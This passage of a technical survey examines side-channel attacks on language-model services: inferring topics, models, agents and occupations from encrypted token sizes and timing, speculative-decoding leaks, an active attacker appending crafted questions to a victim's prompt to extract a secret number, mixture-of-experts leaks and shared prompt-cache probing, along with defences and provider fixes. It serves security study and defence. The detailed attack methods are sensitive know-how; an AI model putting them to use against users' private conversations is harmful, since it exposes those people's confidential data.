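At 20% recall, the data are compatible with a precision anywhere from about 1.5% to 100%. At 5% recall, the lower bound drops to 0.4%. Establishing a precision of at least 90% at 20% recall would have required testing about 1.35 million unrelated conversations with no false alarms.

The true precision is probably well above the lower end, since 17 models had no false alarms at 20% recall and eight had none even at 50%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading because the projections extrapolate from the test set, and real traffic may differ. They still take the consistency across models as a sign that the risk is real. Microsoft, where both work, adds in its own account that the volume and diversity of the data limit the estimates.

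The choice of unrelated questions probably also makes the attack look more effective than it is. The questions ranged from rainbows to coding courses, and few are likely to have been close to the target. An answer about tax evasion should look more like one about money laundering than those answers do, so false alarms may be concentrated among people who ask about the law for innocent reasons.

An eavesdropper watching a single suspect can tolerate a much higher false-positive rate. Suppose one in ten of this person's conversations is about the topic. Even with the pessimistic false-positive rate of 0.13%, a flag would be right about 95% of the time. The evidence that Whisper Leak can confirm suspicions about one person is much stronger than the evidence that it can search a whole country's traffic.

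### Reconstructing a whole conversation

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) returned to recovering text when several providers had begun to hide token lengths. The attacker first uses the target app as an ordinary customer and records several thousand conversations along with the traffic they produce. The researchers used medical and legal prompts, sorted into ten topics in each field.

The attack first uses a classifier to predict the topic from the victim's traffic. A second model selects the recorded conversations whose traffic is most similar. A language model on the attacker's computer uses these as examples to generate a likely response, choosing only tokens that fit the observed lengths. Another model predicts prompts that would have led to that response. The attacker sends these prompts to the real service, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and adds the closest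 matches to the examples. This process runs for up to three rounds.

Their survey of existing services may be more useful than the attack. They found that the chatbots run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which they did not attack, grouped and padded tokens so heavily that an eavesdropper saw only messages of several thousand bytes. The same companies' APIs grouped about two tokens to a message and did not pad them. Developers who build their own chatbot on such an API usually send the text on to the user's browser one token at a time, over a new encrypted connection without padding. An eavesdropper near the user sees only this second connection, so the API's grouping of tokens doesn't protect the user.

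The table shows how often the classifier got the topic right on four services. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Service | Tokens per message | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 1 | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | 1 to 3 | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | About 2 | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot the researchers built on GPT | 1 | 92.0% | 89.2% |

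For DeepSeek's services, the classifier also used the number of tokens that arrived together, a pattern that comes from techniques such as speculative decoding.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that they recovered 95% of conversations on average, counting a conversation as recovered if the reconstruction was at least 50% similar to the original. That threshold is easy to meet in the medical data, where the prompts were structured questionnaires that share much of their wording. Before any reconstruction, the similar conversations from the database already scored 0.94 for closeness in meaning to the victim's prompt and 0.86 for closeness to the response. The attack raised both scores to at most 0.96.

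The legal data are a better test because the prompts varied more. On DeepSeek's chatbot, the retrieved examples had a character-by-character similarity of 0.42 to the actual responses, compared with 0.90 for the reconstructions. The reconstructions reached only 0.49 on the GPT-4o API, which grouped tokens. Reconstructed prompts never scored far above 0.45 on any service. An eavesdropper who knows which specialised app somebody is using, and has practised on it, can therefore sometimes reconstruct a response well. The results don't extend to arbitrary conversations on a general chatbot.

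### Identifying the model and the type of task

The eavesdropper has to know which model a service runs to attack it in this way. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether the traffic reveals the model. They published recordings of 60,000 exchanges with ten models, made by sending each model 60 prompts 100 times each. The prompts fell into six categories, including summarizing, writing code and solving mathematical problems. Another 2,838 recordings came from teams of AI agents working on ten types of task.

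The paper's summary reports an accuracy of 97.7% for identifying the model, 76.7% for the category of the prompt and up to 90.7% for the agents' task. Accuracies in the main experiments were lower, at 95.7%, 67.4% and about 86%. All are well above the 10%, 17% and 10% expected from guessing.

The summarizing prompts were much longer than the others, so the size of the user's request alone was enough to identify the prompt category with 52% accuracy. To make the task harder, the researchers used only the traffic from the model to the user. The 67.4% figure is based on that traffic, for prompts the classifier had not seen. Code and mathematics were the hardest categories to tell apart, since both lead to long, step-by-step answers with similar timing.

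Statistics on bursts, meaning runs of consecutive packets in one direction, were enough on their own to identify the model with 94.2% accuracy. The size of the smallest burst in a response hardly varied within a model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that fixed records in the serving software may contribute to this pattern. If each message included the model's name, for example, a longer name would make every message longer, and the attack would partly be measuring the length of the name. A provider could remove that difference much more easily than differences in how the models write.

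The test conditions favour the attacker in other ways. The test was a closed world, meaning that every conversation came from one of the ten models and every prompt from one of the six categories, so the classifier never had to recognise traffic that fitted none of them. Although the paper's title includes the word "cloud", the researchers ran downloadable models of about 3 to 15 billion parameters on their own server. They recorded the traffic at the client or, for the agent teams, inside the machine, before internet delays could affect it. They also assumed the eavesdropper knows where each conversation starts and ends.

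The fingerprint weakens when conditions change. Adding standard instructions before and after the prompts cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the randomness of the answers cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Doubling the candidates to 20 models lowered it only to 92.2%.

An eavesdropper doesn't need to see all of an agent team's traffic. From a single agent's connection, the classifier identified the type of task with 67 to 78% accuracy, depending on how the team was organized. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was tested on teams organized differently from those it was trained on.

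### Recognising agents and their users

An agent that searches the web, runs code or draws pictures produces more distinctive traffic than a chatbot that only writes text. When it draws a picture, for example, it sends a short description, pauses, and then sends a large amount of data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to identify which agent someone was using. Their attack, AgentPrint, targeted GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT that users can publish in OpenAI's store.

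The researchers wrote prompts that made each agent do its particular job, since an email-writing agent answering a health question looks like any other chatbot. They divided the traffic into short slices of time, counted the packets and bytes in each slice, and trained a neural network to identify the agent from these counts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.866 across 50 agents. When users could also be talking to agents outside the 50, the median F1 score per agent stayed above 0.80.

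Hiding token lengths does little against this. Padding each message to a multiple of 32 bytes makes short words look alike, but it doesn't hide a picture download or a ten-second wait for another company's server.

AgentPrint's second step infers a user's occupation from the agents they use. Somebody who often uses a diagnosis agent and a medical search agent, for example, probably works in medicine. Zhang, Deng and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and checked whether the user's group was among their top three guesses. Random guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time if the groups were equally common. They succeeded for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all 923 occupations in their data.

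For 49 real people the figure was 69.1%, but this test used the participants' preferences among agents instead of weeks of recorded traffic. It therefore supports inferring occupation from agents, but the complete attack remains untested on real users. An eavesdropper would also first have to pick out the agent's traffic. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a paper about finding unapproved agents on company computers, Canale and Soulis (2026) note that connections to AI services often run through delivery networks shared with unrelated websites, or through relays with innocuous names.

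### Padding, batching and packet injection

Random padding adds a string of random length to each message. Cloudflare put the string in an extra field next to the token. Existing apps ignore that field, so customers didn't have to change their software. In Cloudflare's example, the token " is" gets ten characters of padding and " a" gets 29, so the message with the shorter token is longer.

Random padding hides the length of individual tokens well, but the noise averages out over a long response. If the padding is chosen uniformly between 1 and 36 characters, it adds an uncertainty of about ten characters to the length of one token, but only about one character to the average over 100 tokens. It doesn't change the number of messages or their timings. Padding every message to one fixed size would remove the size differences, but it would use more bandwidth, and the timings would still be visible.

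Batching here means sending several tokens in one message, not running several users' requests through the model together. The eavesdropper sees only the total length of each group, and fewer time gaps. If the model generates a token every 20 milliseconds, groups of five reach the user every 100 milliseconds, and the first word appears 80 milliseconds later than it would without batching. Larger groups hide more but make the text arrive in visible jerks. If the service sends the whole response at once, the eavesdropper can no longer see the sequence of lengths and gaps, but can still see the total length and the total time.

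Packet injection sends fake messages of realistic sizes at random intervals among the real ones. This obscures message sizes and timings without delaying any text, but it doubles or triples the traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or measured all three on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked unusually badly.

| Defence | Host | Score without it | Score with it | Fall in points | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
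| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | 4.5 | More bandwidth |
| Groups of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | 3.5 | Less smooth streaming |
| Packet injection | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | 4.8 | Two to three times the traffic |

They tested padding on real responses, with Microsoft's defence switched on and off, but simulated the other two defences by altering recorded traffic. On most of the other models they tried, groups of five removed most of the risk. The benefit of injection varied widely between models. When the attack used only packet sizes, injection lowered its score on Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but had no effect on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

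A fall of four or five points can matter a great deal to an eavesdropper searching everyone's traffic, though it probably matters little to one watching a single suspect. In the main experiment, the attack scored 91 to 93% on Claude 3 Haiku and Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, about the same as it scores against the defences, but its projected precision at 20% recall was only 1.2 to 1.5%. The classifiers made a few mistakes among the 2,340 unrelated conversations instead of none, and with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, that is enough for false alarms to far outnumber real targets. This may be why McDonald and Bar Or consider the padded service no longer a practical risk under current techniques, even though the attack still scores 93% on it.

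Grouping tokens is a less dependable defence on its own. Qwen2.5 Plus averaged 4.4 tokens per message and was still among the most exposed models. The providers that grouped tokens probably did so to send fewer messages rather than to protect against eavesdroppers.

### What providers changed

Weiss and colleagues began notifying companies on 1 February 2024. Within a month, most had acknowledged the problem and fixed it. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not replied after six weeks of messages. Cloudflare began padding responses from the models it hosts and all streamed responses from other providers that pass through its gateway. It said it had seen no malicious use of the attack.

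These fixes were incomplete. Zhang, Wu and colleagues observed that OpenAI and others padded only their web chatbots, not their APIs. This is consistent with the Whisper Leak recordings, in which OpenAI's API models sent one token per message and the message sizes revealed the topic.

McDonald and Bar Or began a second round of notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft, for models hosted on Azure, in October. According to Microsoft, OpenAI and Azure added a field named "obfuscation" that contains text of random length, and Mistral added a similar one named "p". Other providers, which McDonald and Bar Or don't name, declined to make changes for various reasons or never answered. The main results all predate the fixes, so they describe how exposed these services were in 2025 rather than now.

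Published information about which providers protect which services ends in November 2025. The September 2026 benchmark used the researchers' own server, so it doesn't show which commercial services pad their traffic in late 2026. Developers can check whether the streamed messages they receive contain a padding field. They should also check the connection between their app and its users, which the provider's padding doesn't cover.

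Microsoft recommends that users choose providers with such defences, turn off streaming where possible, avoid discussing sensitive topics on untrusted networks and use a VPN, which carries all of a user's traffic through one encrypted tunnel. A VPN makes it harder for someone watching the local network to tell which packets belong to a chatbot. But someone watching the connection between the VPN and the chatbot can still record the same packet sizes and times, though they may not know which VPN customer is having the conversation.

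## What does the speed of generation give away?

The speed of a streamed response depends partly on how predictable its text is, because many services use methods that generate easily predicted tokens faster. An observer on the network path can use the resulting pauses to tell some prompts and topics apart. Even if a service sends the whole response at once, the total time indicates roughly how many tokens the model generated. That number can reveal the language of a translation or the outcome of a classification.

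### How speculative decoding makes timing depend on content

A model that generates one token per pass takes about as long to generate a predictable token as a surprising one. With speculative decoding, one pass of the large model can produce several tokens. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and discards the rest. If it accepts every guess, it adds one more token.

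Suppose a medical chatbot is about to write "Thank you for your question. Your rash looks like shingles." Each word or full stop is one token, and the small model guesses three tokens at a time.

| Pass | Small model's guesses | Accepted | Large model adds | Tokens gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thank, you, for | All three | your | 4 |
| 2 | question, full stop, I | question, full stop | Your | 3 |
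| 3 | symptoms, sound, like | None | rash | 1 |
| 4 | looks, like, eczema | looks, like | shingles | 3 |
| 5 | full stop, You, should | Full stop | End of reply | 1 |

If each round of guessing and checking takes 25 milliseconds, the reply takes 125 milliseconds. The large model alone, at 22 milliseconds per token, would take 264 milliseconds.

If the diagnosis is instead eczema, as the small model guessed, the large model accepts all three guesses in pass 4 and adds the full stop. The pattern changes from 4, 3, 1, 3, 1 to 4, 3, 1, 4, and the last visible token arrives 25 milliseconds earlier. Both replies have 12 tokens, but an observer who knows the two patterns can tell which diagnosis the patient received.

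If the service puts all the tokens from a pass into one message, the message sizes reveal the pattern. If it sends each token separately, the timing reveals it, because tokens from the same pass arrive almost together, followed by a pause.

The average speed depends on the content too. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, a pass with k guesses produces on average

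1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

tokens. With three guesses, this is 3.4 tokens when a is 0.9 and 1.9 when a is 0.5, so predictable text streams almost twice as fast.

### Which methods leak

Carlini and Nasr classified 11 ways of making language models more efficient. Three speed up every token equally and don't leak information through timing. The other eight do more work on some tokens than on others, so their timing leaks information. The researchers confirmed this leak in the five that had public code and inferred it for the remaining three from how those methods work.

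| Method | How it saves work | Does its timing leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to imitate a large one | No |
| Quantization | Stores and multiplies numbers at lower precision | No |
| FlashAttention | Organizes memory access to suit the hardware | No |
| Speculative decoding, SpecInfer | One or more small models guess ahead | Yes, tested |
| Medusa | Extra parts of the large model guess ahead | Yes, tested |
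| Lookahead decoding, consistency models | The model works on several future tokens at once | Yes, tested |
| Speculative streaming, parallel decoding | Variants of guessing ahead without a separate small model | Yes, inferred |
| Mixture of depths | Skips some of the model's layers for easy tokens | Yes, inferred |

A "no" in the table means only that the method adds no content-dependent timing of its own. A quantized model still takes longer to write a longer answer.

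Speculative decoding is now a standard feature of serving software. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's inference software among the systems with built-in support.

### Telling prompts and topics apart

In their simplest test, Carlini and Nasr asked a model for either 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order. They trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the two prompts using the time gaps between encrypted packets. They limited every response to 150 tokens so that its length would not reveal the prompt. On the open-source systems, the classifier identified the right prompt almost every time. This pair of prompts made the task easier, because counting produces very predictable text and random numbers are hard to predict.

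They then tried to distinguish requests for medical advice from requests for coding help, using conversations that were not in the training data. ChatGPT played the user in each eight-round conversation. By the end, the attack identified the topic in 89.5 to 99.8% of cases, depending on the method. With only two possible topics, guessing would have been right half the time.

The researchers couldn't see which methods commercial services used, so they compared how quickly the services handled easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long on both. The January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo was about 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on easy requests. The two-prompt attack also worked better on each successive version.

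On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models the researchers tested, the attack told the two number prompts apart with 94.7% accuracy. On Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was only 60% at first, because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. Once the researchers used packet size to correct the timings, accuracy rose to 100%.

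Results on the ChatGPT website were weaker. A neural network using both packet sizes and timings identified which of ten languages a story was in with 48 to 49% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It distinguished medical from programming questions with 79 to 82% accuracy. That test used only 40 questions, asked 20 times each, so the network may partly have learned to recognize particular questions.

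A timing profile can also go out of date. An attack trained on one day still worked on the Claude models a month later. Its accuracy declined gradually on GPT-4 and suddenly fell to chance on GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran that model.

All these figures describe services as they were in 2024. Carlini and Nasr's attack is still one of only two that *Speedbumps* (2026) cites as evidence for side channels in speculative decoding. In the Whisper Leak tests of 2025, timings still revealed something about the topic. In 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues saw more variable gaps on mathematical prompts, but they couldn't tell how much of the variation came from generating the tokens and how much from the way the server sent them.

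### An attacker who can add to the prompt

The strongest results in Carlini and Nasr's paper require an active attacker, who can add text to the victim's prompts and make the victim's software send them repeatedly. The attacker can't read the rest of the prompt or the reply and sees only how long the model takes.

In one experiment, the victim's prompt was one of 1,000 known questions. The attacker added 100 different instructions to it, one at a time, such as "speak like a pirate when answering", and timed each response. Combining the 100 timings identified the question every time. Twenty timings were enough if the researchers ignored network delay.

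The other experiment recovered part of a secret. The prompt contained a number from 1 to 1,000, and the attacker added a yes-or-no question about its first digit. The researchers looked for a wording that the large model would interpret correctly but the small model would not. With the best wording, the small model always predicted "no".

The large model accepted the guess "no" if the digit was wrong, so the second token could follow at once. If the digit was right, the model rejected the guess and the second token had to wait for another round of guessing. The attacker could therefore tell from the delay before the second token whether the digit was right.

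The plainest wording of the question revealed the answer 56.2% of the time. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase it, kept the rewordings that worked best and repeated this for ten rounds, which cost about 20 cents. This raised the success rate to 97.2% with a large model of 7 billion parameters and 99.3% with one of 70 billion.

The researchers say in the paper's summary that the attack can recover phone and credit card numbers on open-source systems, but their experiments used only numbers up to 1,000. They propose asking about the remaining digits in the same way and then testing the few numbers still possible. A 16-digit card number would take up to 144 questions, nine for each digit. At an error rate of 2.8%, about four of the answers would be wrong, so the attacker would have to repeat questions. Models may also answer questions about the eleventh digit less accurately than questions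 about the first.

The attacker's position is also unusual. Carlini and Nasr imagine a malicious company whose research tool runs on the user's device and builds the prompts there. The company controls the template and can time the traffic, but never receives the user's text. A company that supplies the software could often find an easier way to take the data, and anyone who could read the replies could just ask the model for the number.

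### Fingerprints from accepted guesses

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) uses message sizes to work out how many guesses the large model accepted in each pass. The imagined victim asks a medical chatbot one of 50 questions, such as "What causes shingles?". The attacker sends each question up to 30 times beforehand, records the sequences of message sizes and trains a classifier on them.

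The table shows how often the classifier picked the right question. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Method | Source of the guesses | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 | Reworded questions, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD | A small model | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
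| LADE | Word sequences the model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% | Not tested |

The first two columns of results are for an attacker who knows the exact wording of all 50 questions. When the victims used different wording, accuracy fell to 40% or less. In a harder test, the researchers trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases. It named a disease with similar symptoms 23 to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random picks from that list. An eavesdropper could learn something about a patient's complaint this way, but would usually guess wrong.

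Message sizes also depend on word lengths, so the researchers checked how much of the leak came from speculation. They padded every token to the same length, which left only the number of tokens in each message visible. At temperature 0.3, the attack still identified 40 to 50% of the questions with LADE and about 80% with BiLD. Padding individual tokens, the usual remedy for the token-length attack, therefore does not prevent this one.

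The EAGLE figures come from a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the client. On the same server, an attack like Carlini and Nasr's, which used only the gaps between packets, reached 14.4% accuracy, which dropped to 6.4% under simulated heavy load. Timing that separates two very different prompts almost perfectly may therefore be of little use for identifying one of 50 similar prompts.

Wei and colleagues report that heavy load did not affect their own attack, because it doesn't change message sizes. This reasoning holds for a server that sends each pass's tokens together. But in this test, they had modified the server to send tokens separately, and they regrouped packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. Long or irregular delays could cause packets to be grouped incorrectly.

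### Extracting text from the store of guesses

An ordinary customer can exploit REST in another way. REST looks up the most recent words of the response in a store of text and proposes the words that followed them there. If several tokens arrive together, the customer learns that the accepted guesses came from the store, which a provider might have filled with company documents or other users' conversations.

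Wei and colleagues tested this on a store of 120,000 public chatbot conversations. They extracted 70,000 different sequences in three hours by asking the model for random paragraphs, 190,000 by asking for paragraphs built from common English words, and 200,000 by asking it to continue sequences that had already leaked.

These counts are a poor measure of how many secrets an attacker would find, since many of the sequences are probably everyday phrases. The attacker also has to get the model to write a passage before the timing can confirm that the passage is in the store. The simplest protection is to fill the store only with public text.

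### What the total time reveals

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) uses the total time of a response, which is visible even without streaming, to estimate the number of tokens. The paper tests this method on translation and classification.

Models split text in some languages into more tokens than in others. Suppose two translations are both 120 bytes long, but one takes 0.6 seconds to generate and the other takes 1.2. At 20 milliseconds per token, the first has 30 tokens of four bytes each and the second has 60 tokens of two bytes each. To infer the language, the attacker compares the bytes per token and the ratio of output length to input length with profiles built from 1,000 practice translations per language.

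In tests between a client in Ohio and a server in Oregon, the attack's average precision was 76 to 83% on three translation models, choosing among 10 to 13 languages. It always identified Chinese and Russian but often confused related languages. With the model Tower, its precision for Spanish was 52%. The attack also required many translations by the same user. With exact token counts instead of timings, precision on Tower was 82.5% after 50 translations but 48% after one.

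In the classification tests, a model chose one of two labels and then explained its choice. Explanations for one label tend to be longer. In one task, Gemma 2 wrote more when it judged two arguments to be different than when it judged them similar. The attacker guesses the label from whether the response is longer or shorter than a cut-off, which depends on the length of the input.

When the attacker had exact token counts and the example explanations in the prompt were similar in length for each label, the attack on Gemma 2 averaged 63 to 67% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 15 points when the examples were longer for the label that the model explained at greater length. With such examples, the attack on GPT-4o over the internet reached 74.7% using only response times.

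Both labels were equally common in these tests. If the task were to flag a disease that one patient in 20 has, an attack that was right 75% of the time for each label would be correct in only about 14% of the cases it flagged.

The correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987 on the researchers' own machine, where the model handled one request at a time, but 0.370 on the commercial service, GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that speculative decoding, other customers' requests and network delays all contributed to the difference. To compensate, the attacker sent a request of their own every minute to measure the current speed. Speculative decoding may make the total time less informative while adding a more detailed pattern to the stream.

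The same argument should apply to models that write hidden reasoning before they answer. A longer pause before the first visible token would suggest more reasoning, and perhaps a harder question. *Time Will Tell* included no such models, so its results don't show how much the pause would reveal.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts (MoE), in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, the experts. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from a complete record of which experts a model had used at every layer. Getting that record is the difficult part of an attack, and they assume the attacker already has it.

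Response times reveal some information about the routing. *MoEless* (2026) describes how popular experts become overloaded and delay the whole step. But the step's duration depends on the tokens of every user in the batch, so it is hard to infer one person's text from it. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) considered it difficult to capture expert patterns by timing responses, and instead ran a program on the victim's machine.

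*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a leak between customers that doesn't depend on timing. It affects models in which each expert accepts a fixed number of tokens from the batch and drops the rest. The attacker fills an expert until one place is left, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the two tokens tie for that place, and their order in the batch decides which one gets it. The attacker swaps the order and checks whether the model's output for their own text changes.

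The attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 characters, but only on the first two layers of a model and with common English words spelled out letter by letter. The attacker also needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and the same victim prompt in every batch. Yona and colleagues call the attack currently infeasible against real systems. A provider can prevent it with a routing method that doesn't let one user's tokens affect another's.

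### Defences and what they cost

A service can hide the gaps between tokens by sending messages at a fixed rate. When no token is ready it sends an empty message, and when several are ready it holds some back. Empty messages must be the same size as real ones, or an observer could ignore them.

Carlini and Nasr used delays they had measured on GPT-4o to estimate the overhead of sending messages at a fixed rate. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but increased traffic by 50 to 300%. At one message every 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic fell below 10%, and each token arrived 4 to 13 milliseconds later. That interval allows only 12.5 messages per second, so a service that generates 100 tokens per second would have to put eight tokens in each message. A fixed rate also leaves the total length visible, because the messages stop when the answer ends.

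Grouping the tokens from several passes obscures the pattern of accepted guesses. When Wei and colleagues combined 20 passes, the attack's accuracy fell from 65% to 9.2% for LADE and from 49.2% to 11.2% for BiLD, but only from 100% to 52% for REST. If each pass took 25 milliseconds, grouping 20 of them would mean the user saw new text every half second.

Padding every message to 1,024 bytes made the attack no more accurate than guessing. Wei and colleagues estimated that this padding increases the data sent 230-fold, but they counted only the text. If each message also carries 150 bytes of formatting, the increase is about eightfold.

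Switching speculative decoding off removes its pattern. Wei and colleagues cite speed-ups of two to five times from the method, so without it a response would take two to five times as long to generate. If a provider switched it off only for medical conversations, those conversations would be recognizable by their slowness.

None of this stops an attacker from using the total time. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie calculated that delaying every translation to match the language that needs the most tokens would make responses about 13% slower on average for two of the models and 93% slower for Tower. The service would also have to pad the text, by 67 to 108% on average. For classification, they asked for a 60-word explanation whichever label the model chose. This cut the attack's success on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but on Gemma 2 it rose from 79.3% to 80.3%.

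## How can a shared prompt cache reveal another customer's text?

If customers share a prefix cache, anyone with an account can test guesses about what other customers have sent, because the service returns the first token sooner when a prompt starts like an earlier one. This works best for checking whether a known, long document is in the cache. Researchers have also filled in the blanks of known forms and recovered unknown prompts one token at a time, but the number of guesses needed rises steeply when the text is hard to predict.

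### Blocks and chained keys

vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and stores the results for each full block under a cache key. (This key has nothing to do with the keys in "keys and values".) The cache key is a hash, a short code computed in such a way that two different inputs practically never produce the same one. As Sun and Xiao describe, each key depends on the block's own tokens and on the key of the block before it:

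key 1 = hash(salt, tokens 1 to 16)

key 2 = hash(key 1, tokens 17 to 32)

key 3 = hash(key 2, tokens 33 to 48)

Without the optional salt, the keys depend only on the text, so two customers who send the same text get the same keys. Because the keys are chained, a match on key 3 means all 48 tokens are the same, and the same sentence in the middle of a different prompt has different keys. When a prompt arrives, the engine looks up its blocks in order, stops at the first missing one, and computes everything from there on.

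Suppose a law firm sends a contract of 2,119 tokens, which fills 132 blocks of 16 tokens with seven left over. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that, for a shared text of this length on a 7-billion-parameter model, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. This is a saving of about 0.9 milliseconds per block. A stranger who sends the same contract would see the shorter time. If only the first 1,000 tokens of the stranger's version match, the first token should take about 95 milliseconds. The first 992 tokens fill 62 cached blocks, but the other eight save no time because the rest of their block is different. A version with a different first word matches no cached blocks and takes the full 150 milliseconds.

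SGLang, another open-source engine, stores its results in a tree and can match text down to a single token, which gives an attacker much finer information.

When an engine needs memory, it usually evicts the least recently used blocks. According to Sun and Xiao, providers say they keep blocks for between about five minutes and 24 hours.

### Three questions an attacker can ask

The simplest attack tests whether somebody has sent a particular text, a question called membership. The attacker already has the text and only needs to check whether it is in the cache.

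In template filling, the attacker knows most of the prompt but not the details a user entered. Many apps insert these details into fixed wording, which the attacker may know from using the same app. Addagada gives the example of a request for a bank account's transactions in a certain month, where only the account number and the month vary.

In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover text without a list of candidates. The table shows the maximum number of guesses each task could take, based on Addagada's figures of eight digits for an account number and 152,000 tokens for a model's vocabulary.

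| Task | What the attacker already knows | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The complete text | 1 |
| Filling in an account number | Everything else in the prompt up to the end of that block | 100 million |
| Reconstructing 16 tokens, one block at a time | The text before them | About 10^83 |
| Reconstructing 16 tokens, one token at a time | The text before them | About 2.4 million |

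The last two rows differ so much because matching single tokens lets the attacker confirm each token before guessing the next, so the total number of guesses is the sum of those needed for each token. With blocks of 16 tokens, a guess with 15 correct tokens looks the same as one with none, so the attacker has to search through combinations of all 16. When tokens are matched singly, a language model can shorten the search further by suggesting likely continuations. If the right token is always among its top ten suggestions, 16 tokens take at most 160 guesses.

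The same applies to a form whose fields are in separate blocks. One hundred possible ages, two sexes and 1,000 diseases make 200,000 combinations, but an attacker who can confirm each field in turn needs at most 1,102 guesses.

Addagada notes that vLLM version 0.26.0 no longer supports blocks of one token, and considers it infeasible to reconstruct free text with blocks of 16. Larger blocks do little to protect forms, because an attacker who knows everything else in the block can check a particular account number with one request. If the user typed an unpredictable remark right after the number, the attacker would have to guess that too.

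### What gets in the attacker's way

For all three tasks, the attacker has to reproduce the prompt from its first token, including any hidden instructions and formatting the app adds. They also need the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but providers usually publish it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* that a cached document of 300 tokens saved 17.68 milliseconds after the right opening and 0.06 milliseconds after a wrong one, which was too little to detect.

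Repeating a measurement is also difficult, because each probe stores its own text in the cache. The attacker has to clear that text before testing the same guess again, and the unrelated requests that clear it usually push out the victim's text too.

Repeated measurements are therefore practical only if the victim's text is cached repeatedly. This is possible for an app's hidden instructions, because the attacker can put them back in the cache by sending the app an ordinary message, but not for a private question that somebody asked only once.

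### Checking for a known document

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which documents a victim had uploaded to a summarizing app they had built on DeepSeek's API. All the app's users shared one developer account. The attacker had a list of 200 documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and the victim uploaded half of them. The attacker then sent each document once and inferred that the victim had uploaded it if the first token of the response arrived within two seconds. The researchers report an accuracy of 89% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

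Knowing that someone has uploaded a particular contract or financial statement could reveal a planned deal. But half of the 200 listed documents in this test were cached. If only two had been, about five of every six hits would have been false.

Sun and Xiao found a way to detect a hit without timing the probe's own response. When a hit lets the engine skip work for one request, every request waiting behind it finishes sooner by the same amount. On an idle vLLM server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. The attacker sends a group of short requests just before the probe and another just after it, and counts how many steps the engine takes to finish them.

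One probing method detected whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98, while real traffic was replayed at up to half the server's capacity. Each reading took from 20 requests for a 4,096-token text to 176 for a 256-token text. Measurements in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* suggest that simply timing the probe works much less well when other customers are active.

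### Filling in a medical form

In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked a simulated medical service running on vLLM. Its users entered their age, sex, disease history and symptoms, how long they had been ill, and what kind of advice they wanted. The service inserted these details into a fixed prompt template, always in the same order.

The attacker first learns how response time depends on the number of cached tokens. For a prompt of n tokens with k cached, prefill time is roughly proportional to (n − k) × n, so caching half the prompt roughly halves the time. After training on 600 practice measurements of 800-token prompts, a classifier correctly identified how many blocks matched the cache in 86% of cases, and how many fields matched in 97%. Counting fields is easier because they start at least one block apart, so an error of one block rarely changes the count.

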